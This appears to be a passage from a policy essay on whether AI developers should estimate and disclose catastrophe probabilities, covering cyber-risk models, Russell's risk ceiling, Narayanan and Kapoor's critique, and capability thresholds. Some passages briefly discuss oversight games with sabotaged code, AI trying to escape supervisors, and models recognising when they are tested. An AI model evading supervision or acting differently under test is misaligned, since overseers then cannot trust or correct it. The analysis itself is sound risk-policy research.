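Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also traced the fall to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower than the baseline's and so left out some of its very high losses. The fall may therefore have more to do with how the simulated experts produced their estimates than with the effects of AI.

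The ranges were very wide. For the ransomware scenario above, the simulated experts' estimates implied a 5 percent chance that yearly damage would be below $8.8 million and a 5 percent chance that it would exceed $1.7 billion, about 200 times as much. Human experts who assessed the same scenario expected a much larger effect from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as judging which step of an attack defenders should focus on.

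This is a stronger argument for a duty to disclose estimates than for a numerical limit. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. Two models that disagree about total damage may still rank three safeguards in the same order, which is enough for a company choosing among those safeguards. To enforce a limit, a regulator needs to know how bad the risk could plausibly be, but models that cover only selected scenarios tend to give a lower bound because they omit other routes to harm.

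Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, still favour quantification. They argue that analysts learn a good deal just by building a model, because they have to write down each step and find out where evidence is missing. The US nuclear regulator has defended its own uncertain calculations on similar grounds. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a model of catastrophe against outcomes that have not happened, and that waiting for those outcomes would defeat the purpose of the model.

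The difficulty is greater for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers how to apply SaferAI's method to them and notes that evaluators have no attack database comparable to those for cybercrime. Experts would have to reason about attacks that have never occurred, so the estimates would depend even more on which experts the company asked.

### Asking for the total directly

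During online discussion of SaferAI's work, a critic questioned whether the many small estimates were worth the trouble. The critic suggested that security experts could instead examine a new model and estimate how much damage it would cause in a year. They could account for effects that the formula leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals, or heavy losses leading companies to improve their defences and governments to intervene. The critic also doubted that agreement on the separate steps meant much. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps, and the modellers have made that choice for them.

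The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and are more likely to understand them in the same way, whereas two people asked to estimate total damage may have quite different attacks in mind. Older research on expert judgement also favoured breaking questions down, though the modellers admitted that it might not apply to their kind of model. Their other reason was that a single total does not show where the risk comes from, so it is little help in choosing safeguards. They conceded that errors in combining the steps might cancel out the gain from asking better questions, and they hope to use both methods and compare the results.

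Nobody has yet tested which method is more accurate for AI risks, so a regulator has little reason to require one over the other and could ask for both. If experts put the total at $1 billion while the detailed model gave $240 million, the company would have to find out whether the model had left something out or the experts had misjudged the total.

### Tegmark's proposal to calculate the chance of losing control

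In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the *Guardian* that companies trying to build superintelligent AI should calculate the probability that humans will lose control of it. His own estimate was about 90 percent. He argued that if several companies independently reached high figures, governments would come under pressure to agree on safety rules.

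Tegmark calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her the project would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, later rejected this account and said the physicists had found such a fire impossible.

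Whichever account is right, the physicists had a theory that let them compare the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent AI would behave. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) comes closest to a calculation. It studies how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a contest to detect sabotaged code. For a stronger system that would win about 91 percent of contests that favor neither side, it estimates that supervision would succeed 52 percent of the time in the debate and 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three games.

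To estimate the chance of losing control from these results, a company would also need evidence on how far the AI's abilities would exceed its supervisors', whether it would try to escape, and whether people could stop it if it did. The company would also have to show that results from games hold for real supervision and for systems much stronger than any yet tested. Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no agreed list of steps like the one for cyberattacks. One of SaferAI's modellers has said that SaferAI's work on loss of control is taking a more qualitative approach. A company could still publish a figure with its reasons, and readers would learn which assumptions it was relying on, though they should not treat the figure as a measurement.

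### Russell's numerical ceiling

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would go beyond disclosure. He has argued in talks and interviews that governments should set a maximum acceptable probability of human extinction and make developers prove that they are below it. He has suggested a limit of about one in 100 million per year. He puts the accepted chance of a nuclear meltdown at about one in a million per year, and reasons that the limit for extinction should be much lower because extinction would be incomparably worse.

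One advantage of a ceiling this low is that regulators may not need a precise estimate to see that a project exceeds it. Even the sceptics' figure of 0.001 in the study that Lohn cites, spread over a century, is about one in 100,000 per year, which is 1,000 times Russell's ceiling. The concerned group's figure was far higher, so the project would have to stop on either estimate. This holds only if such estimates are somewhat informative, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute.

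Proving that a system is below the ceiling would be far harder. An accident record could not do it, because showing with 95 percent confidence that a yearly rate is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years without an accident. A developer might instead point to four independent safeguards, each with a one-in-100 chance of failing, since

(1/100)⁴ = 1/100,000,000

But the safeguards would have to be independent. With a one-in-a-million chance that a single flaw would defeat all four, the risk would be at least 100 times the ceiling. A mathematical proof about the system's behaviour could provide stronger evidence, and Russell has long favoured designs that would allow one. The developer would still have to define "safe" in mathematical terms and show that the proof's assumptions hold in the real world.

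No developer can supply such evidence today, so the ceiling would in practice prohibit any system that might plausibly cause extinction. Russell accepts this because he thinks developers who cannot show that their systems are safe should not build them. The proposal therefore depends less on accurate estimates than on making developers bear the burden of proof when such estimates are impossible.

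## The case against requiring probability estimates

Russell would make developers prove that their systems are safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would instead make anyone who calls for restrictions justify the risk estimates behind them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past frequencies, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by showing a record of accurate forecasts. They think all three fail for existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They conclude that governments could not publicly defend using such estimates to justify burdensome restrictions.

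The argument is about existential risk, whereas SaferAI modelled yearly losses from cyberattacks. Steps in the argument that hold for extinction may not hold for smaller catastrophes.

### No comparable past events

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. Proposed reference classes for extinction caused by AI include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

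A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has replied that people already forecast many of the gravest risks, even though those risks have no clear reference class. The nuclear policy expert James Acton has compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting a US presidential election using only the results before 1804. Acton still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, because forecasters have to ask what would raise or lower the odds. The product manager also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 percent. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70 percent, while some news outlets were still confidently denying that Russia would invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

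This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unusual events cannot be forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and was massing troops on the border, whereas nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligent AI. Their premise still holds for extinction and loss of control, but not for AI-assisted cybercrime, which has past cases to forecast from.

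### No theory that yields the probability

Theory can help scientists estimate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, even though nobody has recorded one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help physicists calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how governments respond to it, and no physical law connects them.

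Some philosophers have tried to supply a model. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne described four ways in which humanity might survive. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. Failing that, the AI's goals might be harmless, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail. Someone with no idea about any of them might give each a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed:

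0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how easily this 6.25 percent figure changes. People may need AI to detect dangerous AI, and that works only if the detecting AI has harmless goals itself. So if AI lacks harmless goals, detection is more likely to fail too. Raising detection's chance of failure to 75 percent raises the total to about 9.4 percent. But if there are four more routes to survival that nobody has thought of, each with a 50 percent chance of failing, the original 6.25 percent falls to 0.39 percent.

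Multiplying guesses has misled professional forecasters on much easier questions. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed that Trump had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. The blogger titotal suggests in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that Silver probably overlooked how closely the stages were connected.

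Building a model can still be instructive, as Jackson and colleagues argue, but that does not make its output a well-supported probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) found no standard method for calculating the chance of an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes routes to disaster but does not estimate their probability, because an estimate would need "an explicit probabilistic model and supporting evidence". This premise therefore also holds for existential risk.

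### Forecasts of rare events are hard to check

Without frequencies or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements of existential risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude. The wording of the question can matter as much as who answers it. In a survey cited by titotal, 912 American college graduates gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. When researchers showed people from the same sample examples such as the chance of death by lightning, then asked them to fill in "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million. The respondents were members of the public, not experts, but at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

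A track record might show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it cannot do so for very rare events, and they support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G greatly overstates the rarest risks. Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01. Only a fraction ε of events is affected, and under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, F's average advantage over all events is of order ε². Chance variation in an average of *N* scores is about √(0.1/*N*). For F's advantage to stand out, *N* must be of order

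1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts.

Under the Brier score, another common scoring rule, the number is on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect G's habit from the evidence.

They overstate the difficulty. F and G answer different sets of questions, and 99 percent of those questions concern events likely enough for G to report the truth. A contest made up entirely of rare events would expose G much sooner. Suppose G gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1 percent were right, the chance of seeing none would be only

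0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a few hundred questions would cast serious doubt on G's figures. What such a contest could not show is that skill at forecasting volcanic eruptions or bank failures carries over to superintelligent AI.

A Metaculus employee argues that people have reason to discount someone's views on AI risk if that person is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones, because those forecasts can be scored. But correctly predicting when AI will reach some level of ability shows little about whether people could control it at that level.

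### What governments can defend in public

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. Such a ban would place a large burden on the people and companies that benefit from open models, and a government could not justify that burden by citing a forecaster's hunch.

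This is persuasive against a restriction whose only support is an unexplained probability. But officials can often defend a precaution without settling on a probability at all. A RAND report of October 2025 explores what would have to be true for measures against AI risk to be worth their cost. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a restriction costs $10 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance *p* of a disaster costing $10 trillion. It breaks even when

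0.5 × *p* × $10 trillion = $10 billion

which gives *p* = 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. Officials would have to defend only the claim that the risk is higher than that. If credible estimates lie on both sides of 1 in 500, the calculation does not settle the matter. A precaution that costs $10 million and works equally well breaks even at 1 in 500,000, so the case for it survives far more disagreement.

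Officials could get the loss figure from insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes extending the US government's exercise on hypothetical terrorist attacks to severe AI risks.

A company that releases a dangerous model acts on the controversial belief that the danger is small, and the people it endangers could reasonably reject that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government owes an explanation to those it restricts, but it also owes one to the people who bear a serious risk it permits. Their argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a poorly supported probability cannot justify a burdensome restriction by itself.

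### Weak estimates do not show that the risk is small

Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". Readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The Metaculus employee made a similar point by asking "by how much?"

One reader imagined reliable news that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years, with no information about their intentions. Governments would have no comparable past event and no theory of alien behaviour, yet few people would advise them to ignore the news. In Grossi's example, too, ignorance gave no reason to think the risk negligible, since someone who knew nothing about any of the four safeguards would start by assigning a 6.25 percent chance to disaster.

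Ignorance about a risk is also no reason to think it is high. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5 percent, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his figure is roughly 700 times too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set those reasons aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates. That is a rule about who must produce evidence, and it doesn't measure how large the risk is. The rule has drawbacks when evidence may arrive only after the disaster. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, observes that deep uncertainty makes it tempting to wait, but "delay carries its own risks".

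### False precision

False precision is a different fault from inaccuracy. An analyst who guesses "7.3 percent" may turn out to be right, but still claims to know more than the evidence supports. An honest answer might be as vague as "somewhere between one in a million and one in ten."

Requiring estimates does harm because readers tend to trust a figure more than a phrase, even when the figure is a guess, since most published probabilities come from some method. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 percent and called this techno-optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor would have used that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

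An obvious remedy is to require a range. Suppose an analyst thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in ten thousand or one in ten. The average is

(0.000001 + 0.0001 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 3.3%

Readers who see only "3.3 percent" cannot tell that the analyst thinks the risk is probably one in ten thousand or less. They would know this if the analyst gave a range and explained it.

But the ends of a range need evidence too. Grossi argues that when analysts may have missed some of the possibilities, they have no sensible basis for a number or a range. Four unlisted routes to survival divided the estimate by 16, and unlisted routes to disaster could raise it. An analyst could widen the range until it was sure to contain the truth, but a range of 0 to 50 percent would be too wide to guide a decision. It would be more honest to say, "If these are the only routes to disaster, the risk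 is between 1 and 5 percent." Readers would then know that the range excludes any other routes, though not how much those routes could change the risk.

A limit on risk reflects a value judgement, but stating the limit as a number can make it look like a technical finding. Giving the probability as a range does not solve this problem either.

### Why the comparison with aviation is weak

Supporters of numerical limits often cite aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives three reasons why a similar limit would be hard to set for AI. There is little historical data, AI systems may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and their interactions with society are difficult to model. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have failure records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. The Forum prefers capability thresholds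 for now, because developers can measure capabilities more easily than risk.

The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members have an interest in this conclusion, because they currently write their own capability thresholds and would have to meet any numerical limit. But its reasons are sound, and researchers outside the industry have given similar ones. The Forum also concedes that capability thresholds can miss how people will actually use a system, and that limits on risk would be a more direct basis for decisions "if and when" reliable methods exist. It does not say who would decide whether a method is reliable. If the companies decide, they may never accept one.

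At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together AI developers, SaferAI, the EU's AI Office and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. In the OECD's account of the discussion, under the heading "Beware the analogy", participants noted that frontier AI changes constantly, that data on past incidents are limited and that the systems are general-purpose. Others countered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss numerical thresholds for it.

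The pushback addresses the complaint about novelty well, since a young industry can collect data and improve its methods, but it does not address the complaint about general-purpose systems. A reactor serves one purpose and keeps much the same design for decades, whereas a language model may write a school essay and malicious software within the same minute, and its developer may replace it within months. Participants also warned against holding every danger to the same standard when the evidence differs so much.

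### Objections to limits and objections to disclosure

Most of these complaints are stronger objections to a numerical limit than to a duty to disclose an estimate. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and a company reports one in 12,000, with a plausible range from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The company passes, although its own analysts think the risk could be ten times the limit. It also has a strong incentive to adjust its estimate to fall below the limit. If the law required only disclosure, officials could conclude from the range that the evidence was too weak and ask for more safeguards.

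Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain clearly the method and evidence behind each forecast, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough. They do not ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they want governments to ignore surveys that merely combine researchers' unexplained opinions.

Disclosed figures can be useful even when they are inaccurate, as a slip in the Metaculus employee's reply happens to show. The employee imagined someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and who sees a 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, the person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These figures contradict one another. The scenario with the cyberattack already contributes

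0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

which is ten times the total. Had the person called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake.

Two objections still apply to disclosure. One is that later estimates can cluster around the first published figure without any new evidence. A regulator could reduce this by collecting companies' estimates separately before publishing any. The other is that a legal duty would force analysts to give a figure even if they believe they have no basis for one. The regulator could let them explain why they cannot support a number, but every company might then plead ignorance. To prevent that, the regulator could demand stronger safeguards from any company that gives no estimate.

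### What the critics would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their general approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that governments guard against cyberattacks by paying experts to probe the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and by extending rewards for finding software flaws beyond technology companies. To guard against biological weapons, governments would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. An attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn to use them, and these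 measures work at those steps whether or not AI supplied the plan. The essay argues that restricting the release of models would gain only a few months, because openly available models are not far behind the best closed ones.

They do not rule out precaution, but they require stronger justification for measures that restrict activity before any harm has occurred, that burden companies for what others do with their products, or that bypass the normal legislative process. They describe transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who are more worried about AI.

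Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, place this policy within a broader programme. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk and treat alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, as only one of several defences. They also want institutional reforms, such as faster drug trials so that patients benefit from AI's discoveries. They plan to test AI agents regularly on open-ended research projects, to get early warning of AI that automates AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers from the first round of tests.

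Many resilience measures are worth taking on almost any view of the risk. For example, a hospital that can survive an AI-assisted attack can also survive an ordinary one. Governments still have to decide how much to spend and which dangers to spend it on, and they cannot do that without some view of what is likely. A policy chosen because it helps even when the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is high.

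The case for resilience is weakest for loss of control. Screening DNA orders and patching hospital software would remove some of the ways an AI system could do harm, but a system more capable than its supervisors might find others. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, rejects the critics' view that people can keep the risk low by controlling AI systems without aligning them.

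## Ranges, evidence scores and capability limits as alternatives to a single probability

A regulator who distrusts single probabilities can still ask for more information than "low" or "unlikely". Experts can rate the strength of the evidence on each side, and companies can report a range. Regulators can also use risk estimates indirectly, to set the capability level at which a developer must add safeguards. These options all show more of the uncertainty than a single figure does, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

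### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn would record an expert's view of the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where *C* is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it will not, and *I* is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and an analyst can calculate from them:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- probability = C / (C + N)

For the die described earlier, with one star, two blank faces and three hidden ones, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The formulas give the same Belief (1/6) and Plausibility (1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6) as before, and a probability of (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3.

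Very different triplets can give the same probability. In the study that Lohn cites, people concerned about AI gave a probability of 0.25 for an existential catastrophe. They might have meant either of these:

| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert who gives the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and regards catastrophe as a matter of chance, like drawing a spade from a full pack of cards. An expert who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way.

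Triplets can also show what people disagree about. The study's sceptics, who gave a probability of 0.001, might have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group might have had [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then find the case for catastrophe equally weak and differ only over the case against it. Lohn thinks the real groups probably differed in Belief as well, judging by the arguments that persuaded them.

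The formula for probability is the weakest part of the scheme, because it leaves out ignorance. Lohn suggests that some experts who say "25 percent" may really mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with some evidence for catastrophe and none against. The formula turns that triplet into a probability of 1. Another common method divides ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives 0.625. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this method gives about 0.5, while the formula gives 0.25. A regulator who collects triplets should therefore not convert them back into probabilities.

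### How analysts combine several experts

Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in catastrophe. An analyst must first decide what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean. If they express certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst then multiplies the experts' numbers to see how far they agree:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
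- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the contradiction as ignorance and gets [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the contradiction and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

If the experts instead assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent to ignorance, they do not contradict each other. Each adds some evidence for catastrophe, and their combined Belief rises to 1 − (0.85 × 0.8) = 0.32. An analyst can also discount experts by judging them, say, 30 percent reliable and assigning the other 70 percent to ignorance.

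Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, multiplying their numbers counts the articles twice. For such cases Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average.

| Treatment of the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance, either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Remainder is certainty against, Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
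| Remainder is certainty against, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, 30 percent reliable, Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty against, 30 percent reliable, Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty against, 30 percent reliable, logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two opinions can give a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the method used. A company that could choose the method could pick one that gave the result it wanted, so a regulator would have to fix the method in advance and ask experts for full triplets.

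Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming and concedes that some of the results are paradoxical. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whom Lohn cites, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 percent sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1 percent chance. Combining their judgements with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

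Lohn also admits that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had less practice with them. These measures may be less accurate than probabilities. The argument for them is that they help people understand and communicate a risk, which a regulator may find useful even if forecasts don't improve.

### When Belief is tiny and Plausibility is near one

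Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". But an honest expert would also assign a Plausibility of 1 to any danger that nobody has studied, since the triplet is then [0, 0, 1]. A regulator who banned everything with high Plausibility would ban most technologies in their first years. Relying on Belief alone would be no better, because a company could keep Belief near zero by never looking for evidence of danger.

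The more useful response is to require the company to gather evidence. Suppose an expert starts with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and then studies a year of tests. Reassuring results might change the triplet to [0.001, 0.6, 0.399], which would lower the probability from 0.25 to less than 0.002, while alarming results might change it to [0.3, 0.1, 0.6], which would raise the probability to 0.75. An expert who starts with [0.25, 0.75, 0] also gives a probability of 0.25, but has no ignorance for the tests to remove. It therefore makes sense to wait for evidence in the first case and to decide at once in the second.

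While the tests are under way, the regulator could allow release to a small number of users and require precautions that are cheap or easy to reverse. It would allow wider release if the company produced evidence against the disaster, which lowers Plausibility. This works for dangers that grow with the number of users, such as cybercrime. It is much less suitable for loss of control, where a small trial might itself cause the disaster.

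Tests also cannot remove all uncertainty. Lohn mentions a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, but experts still do not know how real crises will develop or how far leaders will defer to such advice. When such uncertainty remains, the regulator has to decide whether the public or the company should bear its consequences, and cannot use a triplet to settle that question.

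### Ranges and the figure that decides

A range seems to avoid the false precision of a single number. But if the law also sets a numerical limit, officials must say which part of the range they will compare with it. Suppose the limit on the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 1,000, and a company's analysts divide their confidence as follows:

- 60 percent that the chance is 1 in 1,000,000
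- 30 percent that it is 1 in 10,000
- 9 percent that it is 1 in 500
- 1 percent that it is 1 in 20.

The mean is about 0.0007, or 1 in 1,400. The 95 percent upper bound is 1 in 500, meaning the analysts are at least 95 percent confident that the risk is no higher than that.

| Figure that the regulator compares with the limit | Value | Cut in risk needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 1,400 | None |
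| 95 percent upper bound | 1 in 500 | 50 percent |
| Worst case | 1 in 20 | 98 percent |

The same evidence would let the company release its model at once, oblige it to halve the risk, or probably stop the project.

Using the mean makes sense for harms that society can absorb, because errors in many separate decisions tend to balance out. But here the least likely case accounts for about 70 percent of the mean. If the analysts moved one percentage point of confidence from the lowest figure to the highest, the mean would rise to about 1 in 830 and the company would fail. The upper bound would stay at 1 in 500, but it would also stay there if the worst case were 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 20. This insensitivity to the worst case is a serious fault when the harm is irreversible.

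Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with how consequential and irreversible the harm is. A regulator could follow this advice by using the mean for ordinary cybercrime and a high upper bound for pandemics, and asking separately about anything worse than that bound. A worst-case rule alone would often amount to a ban, since people can nearly always imagine something worse.

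An upper bound gives companies a good reason to study the risk, because better evidence can narrow the range, but also a reason to overstate their confidence. Even honest analysts can set the upper end too low if they treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose each of nine steps is equally likely to be easy or hard for a new model. If the steps are independent, the chance that all nine are easy is 1 in 512, and a 95 percent bound will exclude that case. If one underlying ability makes all of them easy or all of them hard, the chance is 1 in 2. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, although AI abilities tend to improve together.

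Bands are a coarser kind of range. A company might report only that the risk lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought several weak sources of evidence together could support at least an estimate of this kind, to the nearest power of ten. Bands stop people from arguing over differences that the evidence cannot support, but they do not help much when the uncertainty covers several bands, as in the example above.

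Wide uncertainty does not matter when every plausible figure leads to the same decision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from an estimate that cybercrime would cause $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It concludes that public online access to a model able to carry out whole network attacks would add more than $1 billion of damage a year anywhere in that range. The decision on access for vetted customers does depend on the starting figure. On the central estimate, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under public access. Rescaling that figure gives about 7.5 percent at the low end of the range and 0.75 percent at the high end. A vetting scheme that reduced exposure to 3 percent would therefore pass at the low end but fail on the central estimate. Because the calculation assumes values for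 the effects of AI, it is more useful for showing which decisions depend on the uncertainty than for setting a limit.

### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Like SaferAI, Koessler and colleagues would work out capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, which they would prefer regulators to set. A company would then rely mainly on these thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

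Koessler and colleagues recommend this indirect route because tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of risk. But without any risk estimate, a company might set its thresholds so that it unknowingly accepts far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A risk threshold in deaths or dollars can apply to both. Setting it before estimating the risk also makes it harder for the company to adjust the threshold to fit the estimate. The company might lower the estimate instead, so Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors and having different people estimate each step of an attack.

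They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. When an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests. It could also leave a capability threshold unchanged if the capability has large benefits or if there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is reasonable advice for a conscientious company, but it would make a weak regulation, because a company can always find good reasons to distrust an estimate. A regulator could fix this by requiring the company to get permission for each exception.

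Whoever sets a risk threshold must also say what it covers. US officials once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch, each of 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. Keeping the limit at 30 would have made the rule three times as strict. For AI, a limit on harm within 12 months would not cover a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. And if companies count only the risk they add to what their competitors' models already pose, each can justify being reckless by pointing out that the others are too.

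### Whether later work has changed the recommendation

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues said that risk thresholds should play a more direct part once estimates became more reliable. Methods have improved since then, but nobody has shown that the estimates are reliable enough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, explicitly keeps Koessler and colleagues' division of roles, using estimates of harm to inform a threshold for cyberattacks but not to decide on releases. It proposes no threshold for biological weapons, citing too little evidence. For AI that automates AI research, it abandons harm estimates and bases the threshold on the pace of AI progress.

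*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) comes closer to basing thresholds on risk itself. It proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it, so that thresholds can rest on measurable probabilities. Crossing a threshold might trigger an audit or a pause. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities unless analysts simplify the network, and experts have little data for estimating them.

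Capability tests have become less dependable than the recommendation assumes. Leading models now solve about 93 percent of Cybench, one of the benchmarks in SaferAI's models, so it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that developers might game tests and that models might recognise when they are being tested.

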